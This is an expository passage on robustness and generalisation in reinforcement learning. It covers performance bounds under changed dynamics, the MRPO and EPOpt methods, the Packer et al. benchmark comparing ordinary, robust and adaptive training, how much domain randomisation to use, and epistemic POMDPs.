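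If the robot instead climbs out of the pit with probability 1/2 at each step, under both $P$ and $P'$, its return from the ledge drops only from 100 to 98.1. Under $P$, the return from the pit is now only about 2 points lower than the return from the ledge, so the first sum in the derivation is far smaller than the general bound allows. Replacing $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ with this difference gives a bound of 1.96, close to the true loss of 1.92. Whether the robot can recover from its mistakes therefore matters at least as much as how often the new dynamics cause them.

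So far the policy has been the same in both environments, however the agent found it. If the policy is optimal under $P$, Lobel and Parr show that its regret under $P'$ is at most twice the bound. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $e=0.01$, such an agent would have a regret of at most 1.65 in the new environment, even with no robust training. The bound doubles because $P$ can overstate the return of the chosen policy and also understate the return of the best policy under $P'$. Overestimation is also a problem in practice. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, describe how agents find and exploit a simulator's errors during training. A simulator that predicts 99% of transitions correctly may be wrong about a single crucial one that the agent can learn to visit repeatedly. Their remedy is to train the simulator against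 an opponent that looks for the policy whose simulated and real returns differ most.

### From a worst case to new environments

Suppose a policy's worst-case return over an uncertainty set is $v$. If all the test environments belong to the set, the policy's return is at least $v$ in each of them, and therefore on average, even if the agent trained in none of them. If a test environment lies outside the set but within $e$ of some member, the return is at least $v-\gamma eR_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. If a fraction $h$ of the test environments lies outside the set at an unknown distance, the expected return is at least $(1-h)v$, because rewards are never negative.

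For example, let $\gamma=0.9$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $v=6$. The policy's return is at least 6 in every environment in the set and at least 5.1 in any environment within 0.01 of the set. If a tenth of the test environments lie outside the set, the average return is at least 5.4, or at least 5.91 if all of that tenth are within 0.01 of the set.

Robustness here implies zero-shot generalisation, however the test environments are distributed within the set. But the guarantee depends on the rewards. If a crash can bring the return down to $-L$, the average is only guaranteed to be at least $(1-h)v-hL$, which for $L=50$ is 0.4 instead of 5.4. The guarantee is also only useful if $v$ is high enough, and the cautious delivery robot's was only 3. Finally, $v$ has to be the true minimum over the set, rather than the policy's score against the opponent it trained with.

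A high mean score across environments does not guarantee a high worst-case score. A policy that scores 100 in 99% of environments and 0 in the rest has a mean of 99, which beats a policy that scores 98 everywhere, but its worst case is 0. Someone who tests the first policy in 100 randomly chosen environments has a 37% chance of seeing no failure.

In practice, training a policy for average return does not reliably produce good worst-case performance. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) reports that domain randomisation over a whole uncertainty set produced policies whose worst-case scores varied greatly with the random seed, even though every run had the same objective. On one version of the four-legged ant, the normalised worst-case score was −0.43 with a spread of 0.96.

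A high mean return still limits how many environments a policy can fail in. If no return exceeds 100 and the mean is 99, at most 2% of environments can score below 50. The CVaR at $\lambda=0.1$ is at least 90, and it can reach zero only when $\lambda$ is 0.01 or less. The environments where the policy fails also cannot be arbitrarily similar to those where it succeeds. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, Lobel and Parr's formula implies that a policy's return can fall by half the possible maximum only if the dynamics differ by at least 0.11 in some state. At $\gamma=0.99$, a difference of about 0.01 is enough.

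### Training on a bound for the worst case

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy*, base a training method on this partial converse. Let $p$ stand for an environment's physical parameters, drawn at random in training, and let $p_w$ be the environment in which the policy does worst. For a fixed policy and rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, they prove that

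$$J(\pi;p_w)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_p\big[J(\pi;p)\big]-\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[\epsilon(p_w,p)\big].$$

The distance $\epsilon(p_w,p)$ is the total variation distance between the two environments' dynamics, averaged over the states that the policy visits in $p_w$ and taken at the time step where this average is largest. A further penalty applies while the policy is being updated. The theorem is essentially the simulation lemma averaged over environments, with a factor of 2 because rewards can now be negative. A good average guarantees a good worst case as long as the worst environment is not too different from the others. If the bad 1% of environments in the earlier example have very different dynamics, the penalty cancels out the whole average and the theorem guarantees nothing about the worst case.

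Their algorithm, MRPO, samples 100 environments in each round and runs one episode in each. It trains on the worst environment and on every other environment whose return is higher by at least $\kappa$ times its distance from the worst. Distance here means the difference in parameters such as friction. With $\kappa=0$ it trains on all 100 environments, which is domain randomisation. With a very large $\kappa$ it trains on little besides the worst environment. The experiments used the worst tenth of the environments instead of the single worst one.

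The theory supports the method only loosely. The theorem's penalty coefficient is $19{,}800\,R_{\max}$ at $\gamma=0.99$, and Jiang and colleagues note that using it would leave very little data to train on, so they tune $\kappa$ by hand instead. They also prove that the worst-case return never falls from one round to the next, but the proof assumes that the worst environments of successive rounds have similar returns, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

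The experiments are more persuasive. They compared MRPO with domain randomisation and with EPOpt, a method that trains only on the worst tenth of episodes. Each method had four training runs per task. The table gives the average return over the training range and the return in the worst tenth of environments.

| Task | Domain randomisation: average / worst tenth | EPOpt: average / worst tenth | MRPO: average / worst tenth |
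|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2,305 / about 1,700 | 1,213 / 1,069 | 2,065 / 1,878 |
| Hopper | 2,250 / 1,254 | 1,903 / 1,440 | 2,257 / 2,048 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,970 / 1,883 | 1,810 / 1,279 | 2,537 / 2,167 |
| Pendulum on a cart | 907 / 239 | 843 / 332 | 929 / 351 |
| Double pendulum | 8,253 / 1,355 | 9,222 / 5,450 | 9,185 / 5,137 |
| Cartpole | 996 / 962 | 895 / 791 | 999 / 988 |

MRPO beat domain randomisation in the worst tenth on every task. Its average was 10% lower on the walker and 15% lower on the half-cheetah, so Jiang and colleagues understate the loss when they say that it does not significantly reduce the average. Surprisingly, EPOpt, which trains only on the worst episodes, scored lower on the worst tenth than domain randomisation did on the walker, half-cheetah and cartpole, although domain randomisation does not focus on those episodes. A likely explanation is that an agent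 learns little from episodes in which it fails completely, and has to learn the task in easier environments first. If so, optimising the worst case directly can be a poor way to improve it.

Jiang and colleagues also tested extrapolation. For example, they trained the walker with friction between 0.2 and 2.5 and body density between 750 and 1,250, then tested it with friction down to 0.05 and density down to 1. MRPO kept higher returns over a wider range than the other two methods, which hardly generalised. Jiang and colleagues infer that both average and worst-case performance in training matter for new environments. The comparison uses the best policies from training and appears only as heat maps, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. The theorem cannot explain this advantage, because it covers only environments from the training range.

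### Robustness as a penalty

MRPO's bound has the form "average minus penalty". Regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training objective to discourage overfitting, has the same form. For several classification and regression methods, researchers have proved that regularising is equivalent to training for the worst distribution near the data. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (Derman and Mannor, 2020) extends part of this result to sequential decisions.

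They suppose that each of $n$ episodes yields its own estimate of the dynamics, $\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_n$. The set $\mathcal M$ contains all distributions over dynamics within a Wasserstein distance $\alpha$ of these estimates. Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one pile of sand into another, counting the amount of sand times how far it travels. For every policy and starting state, they show that

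$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n V_{\hat p_i}\ \ge\ \min_{\mu\in\mathcal M}\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mu}[V_p]\ \ge\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n V_{\hat p_i}-\alpha\,\frac{\beta\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\beta$ is a non-negative constant. The factor $\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ is the one in the simulation lemma, and for the same reason: it limits how steeply a policy's return can change as the dynamics move.

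The formula is useful in practice because it gives a distributionally robust guarantee from ordinary planning, without solving the harder minimisation. However, it subtracts the same penalty from every policy's score, which leaves their order unchanged. One therefore gets a guarantee for the policy with the best average, but never a more robust policy. The theorem also contains a sharper penalty that depends on the policy and could change the choice, but Derman and Mannor give only an upper bound on it. They leave open how tight that bound is, so for reinforcement learning they have shown only one direction of the equivalence.

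If the dynamics of new episodes come from the same unknown distribution as the old ones, and $\alpha$ is large enough, the robust policy's average return in new episodes is very likely to be at least its worst-case value over the set $\mathcal M$. The required $\alpha$ shrinks extremely slowly with more data. With 10 states and 2 actions, halving it takes about a million times as many observations.

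### An equivalence with a weaker kind of robustness

Ten years earlier, Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, had proved the much stronger-sounding result that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is robust. Their theorem uses "robust" in a different sense, so it doesn't contradict the example of the policy that fails in 1% of environments.

Their setting is learning from examples. A learned rule has a loss on each example, between 0 and some maximum $M$. They call an algorithm $(K,\epsilon)$-robust if one can divide the possible examples into $K$ cells, without looking at the training data, such that the loss on a new example is always within $\epsilon$ of the loss on any training example in the same cell. With $n$ independent training examples, it then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

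$$\big|\text{expected loss}-\text{training loss}\big|\ \le\ \epsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The $\epsilon$ term accounts for differences within a cell, and the square-root term for the chance that the training data contain too many examples from some cells and too few from others.

To apply this to policies, one can treat each environment as an example and define the loss as the shortfall from the highest possible return. Dividing each of four physical parameters into ten intervals gives 10,000 cells. Reducing the square root to 0.1 at $\delta=0.05$ would then take about 1.4 million training environments. Xu and Mannor acknowledged this dependence on the number of cells as a disadvantage, and *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) provides tighter bounds.

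Here robustness means that similar examples have similar losses, so a policy that performs equally badly on every example is perfectly robust. The theorem bounds only the gap between training and test performance, not test performance itself. It also assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, so it covers unseen environments from that distribution but not a change in how likely each environment is.

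The "if and only if" concerns a still weaker property. An algorithm is weakly robust if, as the data grow, any amount by which its average loss on a fresh test set exceeds its training loss shrinks to zero, except on test sets whose probability also shrinks to zero. The policy that scores 0 in 1% of environments meets this condition, because any large sample almost certainly contains about 1% bad environments, so the training and test averages are both near 99. Weak robustness is therefore almost a restatement of generalisation, and the equivalence does not guarantee performance in the worst environment. Under the original, cell-by-cell definition, robustness implies generalisation, but *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) notes that a model that generalises well may come from an algorithm that is not robust.

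### Errors that grow and errors that fade

Unlike a learner with fixed examples, a reinforcement learning agent visits different states when it updates its policy, so its data come from a new distribution. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by separating the randomness from the policy. They write the next state as $s_{t+1}=T(s_t,a_t,\xi_t)$, where $\xi_t$ is random noise that the simulator can draw before the episode begins. The noise distribution does not depend on the policy, and once the noise is known, the policy determines the whole episode.

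This also handles small physical changes better. If a cart with no random noise in its motion becomes 1% heavier, it might stop a tenth of a millimetre short of where it used to. The total variation distance between the two outcomes is 1, the largest possible, because they are different points. The simulation lemma therefore gives no useful bound, even though the change hardly matters. Dann and colleagues recommend Wasserstein distance for continuous states partly because it depends on how far apart the states are. Wang and colleagues compare the states directly.

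They assume that everything is smooth, in the sense that small differences in input produce proportionately small differences in output. Moving the state by a distance $d$ moves the next state by at most $L_s d$, and moving the action by $d$ moves it by at most $L_a d$. The policy's action changes by at most $L_\pi d$ and the reward by at most $L_r d$. Run the old and new environments side by side with the same noise, and suppose the new dynamics put the next state off by at most $\zeta$ at each step. If the two robots are $d_t$ apart at step $t$, then

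$$d_{t+1}\le\nu\,d_t+\zeta,\qquad \nu=L_s+L_aL_\pi .$$

If both environments start in the same state and $\nu\neq1$, this gives $d_t\le\zeta(\nu^t-1)/(\nu-1)$. Multiplying by $L_r\gamma^t$ and summing over time steps bounds the change in expected return.

How far apart the robots can get depends largely on whether $\nu$ exceeds 1. If the new dynamics add an error of 1 mm per step, the robots are never more than 1 cm apart with $\nu=0.9$. After 100 steps, they can be 10 cm apart with $\nu=1$ and 138 metres apart with $\nu=1.1$. A different starting position is less harmful because it adds an error only once. Wang and colleagues found the same contrast in simulations of a simple artificial system with episodes of 128 steps. Increasing the shift in the starting state from 1 to 1,000 left the gap between training and test returns at roughly 0.5 to 0.7. The same increase in the shift of the dynamics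 raised the gap from 11 to 73,300.

The lemma gives tighter bounds for policies that react gently, since a smaller $L_\pi$ gives a smaller $\nu$. This fits the idea that smoothness links robustness to generalisation, but the bound is too loose when feedback corrects errors. Suppose the state grows by 10% per step if left alone and the policy subtracts half the current state, so that $s_{t+1}=1.1s_t-0.5s_t$. Errors shrink to 60% of their size at each step, but the lemma adds the two effects instead of subtracting them and gives $\nu=1.6$. Balancing a pole depends on this kind of correction, so the lemma can give a poor bound for a controller that does it well.

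A similar result in *On Training in Imagination* (2026), for deterministic dynamics and endless episodes, assumes $\gamma L_s(1+L_\pi)<1$. If moving the state by 1 cm moves the next state by up to 1 cm, and $\gamma=0.99$, the policy may change its action by only about 1% of any change in the state, a limit few useful controllers meet.

### Contact, collisions and thresholds

Abrupt dynamics break the smoothness assumptions altogether. A ball that hits the edge of a post may bounce left or right depending on a millimetre's difference in position, and a foot either clears a kerb or catches on it. If two states 1 mm apart can lead to states 10 cm apart one step later, $L_s$ is at least 100, and with an error of 1 mm per step the lemma's limit exceeds 10 metres after three steps. Simulators often model contact with very stiff springs, which makes the constants finite but still too large to be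 useful. Wang and colleagues state that their main theorem also does not cover environments with discrete states, because transitions in these environments are inherently non-smooth and a small change in the environment can make a large difference to the reward.

The dynamics can also change abruptly with a physical parameter. A crate on a 20-degree ramp stays put if the coefficient of static friction is 0.37 and slips if it is 0.36. Sliding friction is usually lower than static friction, so once the crate slips, it accelerates. MRPO's practical version assumes that the dynamics change in proportion to parameters such as friction, which isn't true near such a threshold. Jiang and colleagues found that returns outside the training range fell mainly with friction, while density mattered much less. Thresholds may be part of the reason, though running on a slippery floor is harder in any case.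 Rewards can also change abruptly, for instance when a fall ends the episode.

The simulation lemma still holds in these cases, because it compares transition probabilities and does not require neighbouring states to behave alike. Random variation even helps, by limiting how much a small physical change alters those probabilities. If the height of a robot's step varies with a standard deviation of 1 cm, raising the kerb by a quarter of a millimetre changes the chance of tripping by at most about one percentage point. At $\gamma=0.99$, though, a one-point change is enough to halve the return if the robot cannot get up again.

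The worst-case return $v$ is guaranteed for every member of the uncertainty set, however abruptly the members differ, so the guarantee requires no smoothness. For a robot that touches objects, it is therefore safer to include both sides of a threshold in the set, such as a crate that slips and one that does not, than to rely on a bound to extend the guarantee from one to the other.

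## Ordinary, robust and adaptive training compared on changed physics

Ordinary training can use thousands of simulated versions of a robot and maximise the policy's average return over all of them (domain randomisation). Robust training concentrates on the versions where the policy does worst. Adaptive training gives the policy a memory, and the policy learns to adjust to the version it is controlling. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared all three under one protocol. They concluded that ordinary algorithms generalised better than robust and adaptive ones, even though the latter were designed to cope with unfamiliar versions. Their scores for individual tasks support a weaker conclusion.

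### Training on the worst tenth of episodes

The robust method in the comparison was *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016). In each round, EPOpt draws physical parameters for $N$ simulated robots, runs one episode on each and ranks the episodes by return. It passes only the worst fraction $\lambda$ to an ordinary learning algorithm. With $\lambda=1$ this is domain randomisation, and with a smaller $\lambda$ it roughly maximises CVaR. The match is only rough because an unlucky starting position, as well as difficult physics, can put an episode in the worst fraction.

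Using a small $\lambda$ from the beginning made learning unstable. The underlying algorithm makes the actions in good episodes more likely and those in bad episodes less likely, so without the good episodes the agent has little to build on. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all 240 episodes per round for the first 100 rounds, and only the worst ones for the next 100. They then tested the hopper on a grid of torso masses, friction values, joint damping and joint inertia:

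| Training | Mean return | Median | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average hopper | 1,710 | 1,323 | 414 | 352 |
| All episodes ($\lambda=1$) | 3,224 | 3,461 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst half | 3,122 | 3,430 | 1,196 | 984 |
| Worst tenth | 3,063 | 3,286 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst twentieth | 2,889 | 2,939 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Training on varied environments alone nearly doubled the mean. Concentrating on the worst tenth then lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile, a very good trade-off. The trade-off doesn't vary smoothly with the fraction chosen, however. Training on the worst half lowered both the mean and the low percentiles, and going from the worst tenth to the worst twentieth lowered the mean by another 6% while barely improving the low percentiles.

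In another test, Rajeswaran and colleagues kept the torso mass fixed during training and varied only the other three parameters. The policy still generalised to a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when mass had varied in training too. They compared this policy only with one trained on a single hopper, so either the varied parameters or the focus on bad episodes could explain the result.

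### Six tasks in three versions

Packer and colleagues used six tasks. Four were classic control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, swinging up a two-link pendulum (the "acrobot"), and holding a single pendulum upright. In the other two, a simulated robot, the half-cheetah or the hopper, had to walk. Each task had two or three adjustable physical parameters and came in three versions. In the fixed version, the parameters kept their default values. In the random version, they were redrawn for each episode from a range around the defaults. In the extreme version, every parameter came from outside that range. The hopper's friction, for example, was 0.8 in the fixed version, 0.5 to 1.1 in the random one, and either 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 in the extreme one. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the fixed version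 would struggle on the random version and fail on the extreme one.

They scored agents by the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached a goal, such as walking 20 metres. Returns would have been harder to compare, because a heavier robot uses more energy and so earns less reward even if it walks equally well.

Packer and colleagues compared six algorithms. They ran two ordinary ones, A2C and PPO, each by itself, with EPOpt, and with RL², an adaptive method that Duan and colleagues proposed in 2016. A2C trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each state, and makes an action more likely if it turns out better than predicted. PPO works similarly but discourages large changes to the policy in any one update. RL² uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Its inputs include past actions and rewards, and its memory lasts for two episodes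 in the same environment, so it can use the first to find out how the robot responds. They ran the other four algorithms both with a recurrent network and with a feed-forward one, which has no memory.

Each agent trained for 15,000 episodes. The interpolation score is the success rate after training and testing on the random version. The extrapolation score combines three success rates,

$$\sqrt[3]{s_{\text{fixed}\to\text{random}}\times s_{\text{fixed}\to\text{extreme}}\times s_{\text{random}\to\text{extreme}}}\,,$$

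where the first word of each subscript is the training version and the second the test version. The averages over the six tasks, in per cent, were:

| Algorithm | Network | Fixed version | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Feed-forward | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| A2C | Recurrent | 81.3 | 72.2 | 60.8 |
| PPO | Feed-forward | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| PPO | Recurrent | 26.5 | 41.0 | 21.6 |
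| EPOpt with A2C | Feed-forward | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | Recurrent | 9.9 | 20.9 | 5.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | Feed-forward | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| EPOpt with PPO | Recurrent | 5.5 | 15.4 | 10.0 |
| RL² with A2C | Recurrent | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | Recurrent | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Plain A2C extrapolated best. EPOpt helped only with PPO and a feed-forward network, and RL² did worse than plain A2C with either base algorithm. These results are the basis for the conclusion that ordinary algorithms generalise better. The conclusion fairly summarises how reliable the methods were, since someone picking a robust or adaptive method off the shelf would probably have been disappointed. But the best interpolation score came from a robust method.

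### One task decides the ranking

A2C's lead in extrapolation comes almost entirely from the single pendulum. Plain PPO with a feed-forward network never learned to hold the pendulum upright, even in the fixed version, so its extrapolation score on that task was zero, compared with 55% for EPOpt with PPO and 90% for A2C. Over the other five tasks, the average extrapolation scores with feed-forward networks are nearly equal, at 58.4% for A2C, 58.0% for PPO and 60.2% for EPOpt with PPO. EPOpt, the robust method, is clearly ahead in interpolation on those tasks, averaging 86.7% compared with 72.0% for A2C and 78.3% for PPO.

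The clearest evidence for EPOpt comes from the half-cheetah. Both plain PPO and EPOpt with PPO learned the task, succeeding in 97% and almost 100% of episodes on the fixed version, and EPOpt raised the success rate in extrapolation from 39% to 53%. On the hopper, EPOpt roughly doubled the success rate in both interpolation (40% to 81%) and extrapolation (10% to 21%), but the results varied widely between runs. It made little difference on the cart, the car and the acrobot, except that the success rate in extrapolation on the cart fell from 86% to 74%.

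Packer and colleagues infer that EPOpt needs continuous actions, since the pendulum, half-cheetah and hopper tasks allow forces of any size while the other three offer only a few fixed choices. That may be right, but the pendulum and the hopper were also the tasks on which plain PPO interpolated worst, so they had the most room for improvement. Six tasks aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

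The extrapolation score is also a poor test of what EPOpt and RL² are designed to do. Two of its three parts use agents trained on the fixed version, where all the environments are the same. EPOpt can then pick out only unlucky starts, not difficult physics, and RL² has nothing to adapt to. Only the third part, training on the random version and testing on the extreme one, can show whether either method helps, and Packer and colleagues do not report it separately. They also score average success, although EPOpt is meant to improve the worst cases. The extreme version isn't always harder, either. On the hill-climbing task, plain PPO scored higher on extrapolation (90%) than on interpolation (84%), probably because many of the extreme cars had strong engines.

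A safer conclusion from the benchmark is that ordinary training on varied environments is often enough to handle new environments of the same kind. This agrees with the prostate cancer and hopper results described earlier, where much of the benefit of robust training may have come from varied experience.

### Agents that never learned the task

With a feed-forward network, EPOpt with A2C succeeded in only 2.5% of episodes on the fixed version. Because the agent could not do the task in its own training environment, this result provides no evidence about generalisation. The agent probably failed because it had too few updates. A2C normally updates the policy after every 5 to 15 steps, but EPOpt needs a whole batch of episodes to finish before the worst can be identified. Packer and colleagues used batches of 100 episodes, which left only 150 rounds of updates. This affects PPO less because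 it makes several passes over each batch.

The benchmark also gave EPOpt little worst-case training. It used every episode in the first 100 rounds, then only the worst ten from each of the remaining 50, for a total of 500 worst-case episodes. Rajeswaran and colleagues had used 2,400 for the same phase.

With A2C, RL²'s interpolation score fell from 65% when the memory lasted one episode to 46% with two and 41% with five. Remembering more episodes gives the agent more information about the physics, so the score should not fall if training works well. Packer and colleagues conclude that longer histories made training harder.

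Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, suspected that poor implementation caused such results. Packer and colleagues' recurrent networks used one memory for both the policy and the critic. Ni and colleagues found that networks with a shared memory failed to learn two simple tasks, apparently because the critic's training signal drowned out the policy's. They gave the policy and the critic separate memories and used a base algorithm that reuses old experience. On Packer and colleagues' hopper, their recurrent agent matched EPOpt with PPO in interpolation and beat it in extrapolation. Some other settings also had large effects, such as training on stretches of 5 steps instead of 64, which raised the hopper's extrapolation success from 29% to 42%.

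Ni and colleagues also ran the agent on the half-cheetah task from the MRPO experiments. Although it was trained for average return, it did better than MRPO on the worst tenth of environments, which MRPO targets. These comparisons favour the recurrent agent somewhat, because they tried many variants and reported the one that scored best on each benchmark. The agent also took about 17 times as long to train as MRPO for the same number of steps. Even so, the retest is strong evidence that the low scores of adaptive agents in 2018 were not inherent in adaptation, which in principle lets a policy behave differently under different physics.

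### How much variety to train on

If varied training does most of the work, the designer still has to decide how much variety to include. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, studied this on 18 simulated control tasks. They used PPO, SAC (which reuses old experience) and TD-MPC2 (which learns a model of the dynamics and plans with it). Each algorithm trained once with the nominal physics and once with each of four ranges of randomisation. The program varied body mass, joint damping, motor strength, friction and limb length. Three of these, as multiples of their nominal values, were:

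| Range | Mass | Friction | Limb length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.40 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.30–2.00 | 0.80–1.20 |
| Shifted tests | 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.30–1.50 | 0.85–0.95 or 1.05–1.15 |

Every policy was tested on two sets of 15 fixed environments, with ten episodes in each environment. One set's parameters came from the narrow range. The other set used the shifted values in the last row, which lie outside the narrow range but inside the broad and extensive ones.

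In the tests near the nominal physics, narrow randomisation often beat training with no randomisation, but widening the range further could undo the gain. In the shifted tests, policies trained on the broad and extensive ranges did not consistently beat those trained on the narrow and moderate ones, although only the broad and extensive ranges fully covered the test environments. On a task where a robot finger spins an object, narrow randomisation did well with all three algorithms even though the shifted environments were outside its range. No algorithm consistently gained more from randomisation than the others. Hamed and colleagues present the scores as plots and use the best training run for each policy, so the comparison gives little information about how often training fails.

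If the five parameters vary independently and uniformly, all five fall in the shifted ranges in only about 3% of episodes in broad training and about 0.2% in extensive training. This makes the failure of coverage less surprising. The training ranges include the test environments, but the agent hardly ever trains in anything quite like them. It may still learn from similar environments, but it also has to learn about many that the test never uses. Even a policy that maximises average performance over the broad range could do badly in that 3%.

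Experiments with real machines also favour moderate randomisation. The policy in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) survived about as well in simulation when it trained without randomisation, but on the physical bicycle it shook violently and fell at once. Some randomisation was therefore essential, though the simulated survival rates did not show this. For a humanoid robot, *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports an error in forward speed of 0.35 m/s after narrow randomisation, 0.20 m/s with an intermediate range and 0.27 m/s with a wide one. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) found that a small drone flew level even without randomisation but held its height less accurately, while too much randomisation made its control much worse. The paper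 recommends varying mass, inertia and motor properties by 10 to 20%.

These figures apply to particular machines, and the right range depends on how wrong the simulator is. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) recommends that engineers who need precision first measure the robot's important properties, then randomise only what remains uncertain. This shrinks the uncertainty set without making it less likely to contain the real robot.

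### Why variety and pessimism can hurt

Discarding data may explain poor results. EPOpt throws away nine tenths of its episodes in the worst-case phase, and MRPO, which keeps more of them, usually beat it. But discarding data is not always harmful, given how much EPOpt improved PPO on the hopper. Discarded data also can't explain the results of Hamed and colleagues, because domain randomisation keeps all its data.

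Harder optimisation is the best-supported explanation. RL² and EPOpt with A2C often failed even on the fixed version, which has only one environment, so the policy did not have to compromise between different physics and the network did not have to store behaviour for several robots. RL² also discarded no data, which leaves the difficulty of training the network as the likely cause. Ni and colleagues got better results after changing the implementation, which supports this. Variety can also make learning harder. *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) argues that randomising many factors at once makes training slower and harder, and describes an existing remedy that starts with a narrow range and widens it as the policy improves. But variety sometimes helps optimisation. Packer and colleagues found that agents trained on the random version occasionally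 beat those trained on the fixed version at the fixed task.

Limited network capacity is the least tested explanation. If a small network cannot represent good behaviour for every robot in a broad range, a larger one should do better. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that PPO with 16 units per layer did better under changed physics than PPO with 64 on all five tasks, although some of the differences were small. However, these networks trained on a single environment, where a large network may overfit, so the result doesn't settle whether 16 or 64 units are enough for a wide range of environments. Testing that would require varying network size and the breadth of training together.

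The remaining possibility is that a single policy has to compromise, however well it is trained. The half-cheetahs in the benchmark appear to have done so. Those trained on varied physics leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps, which made them slower but harder to knock over. Since the benchmark counts any half-cheetah that covers 20 metres as a success, its scores would barely reflect the lost speed. But when Rajeswaran and colleagues compared an EPOpt hopper with hoppers trained for one particular torso mass, it did almost as well at every mass they tested. A single policy apparently works fairly well for every torso mass in that range. Zhao and colleagues found that variants of PPO with higher training returns tended to do worse under changed physics on four of five tasks, but each correlation rests on only seven variants and is too weak to rule out chance.

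A more direct test is to give the policy the physical parameters, so that it can adjust to each environment instead of compromising between them. Ni and colleagues trained such a policy on the half-cheetah, and it did worse than their recurrent agent, which didn't receive the parameters. Extra information cannot lower the best attainable return, so the informed policy must have been poorly trained. Ni and colleagues attribute this to settings they had tuned for the recurrent agent. Such comparisons can't measure how much a single policy loses by compromising until training is reliable enough for informed policies to outperform those without the parameters.

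The three remaining explanations for the harm done by broad randomisation make different predictions. If optimisation is the problem, longer or better training should close the gap between broad and narrow ranges. If capacity is the problem, a larger network should close it. If compromise is the problem, neither change will help much, but giving a well-trained policy the parameters as input will. Hamed and colleagues varied the range and the algorithm but did not test these remedies, so their results can't distinguish between the three.

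## Policies that must work out which environment they are in

An agent that works out during the episode which environment it is in doesn't have to compromise between several. This helps when friction or mass is hidden. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that it also helps when nothing is hidden, because an agent trained in a limited number of environments doesn't know how to interpret everything it observes in a new one.

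### Uncertainty left over from training

Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can follow a hand-drawn map that shows where they are, or it can peek through the enclosure windows, which finds them 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to rely on maps. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek, even though following the map worked better in every training zoo.

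The map determines where the otters are, so the task is fully observed. What the robot lacks is knowledge of how unfamiliar drawings correspond to places. Let $D$ be its training experience. Many different environments $M$ are consistent with $D$, and combining $D$ with a prior belief gives each of them a probability $P(M\mid D)$. Ghosh and colleagues imagine that each test episode begins by drawing one $M$ from this distribution and keeping it until the episode ends. The agent observes the state but not which $M$ it is in. This makes the task a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. They call it an epistemic POMDP because the hidden part reflects only the agent's ignorance. If the prior is correct, a policy's expected test return equals its return in this problem:

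$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\big[J(\pi;M)\big].$$

When a policy must work out which environment it is in, known results about POMDPs apply. The best policy generally uses memory, and the best policy without memory may have to randomise its actions. In a single known environment, a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is enough. This argument does not assume a worst case or a shift in distribution.

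### Guessing a label until it is right

Ghosh and colleagues tested this on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes in ten categories. The agent guesses a picture's category until it is right and loses a point for each wrong guess. They trained it on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. When its first guess on a new picture was wrong, the agent repeated that guess until it reached the limit of 20. Two variants matched its training performance and did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other ruled out the categories it had already tried. An agent that has learned the category of every training picture never needs a second guess during training, so training doesn't teach it how to make one.

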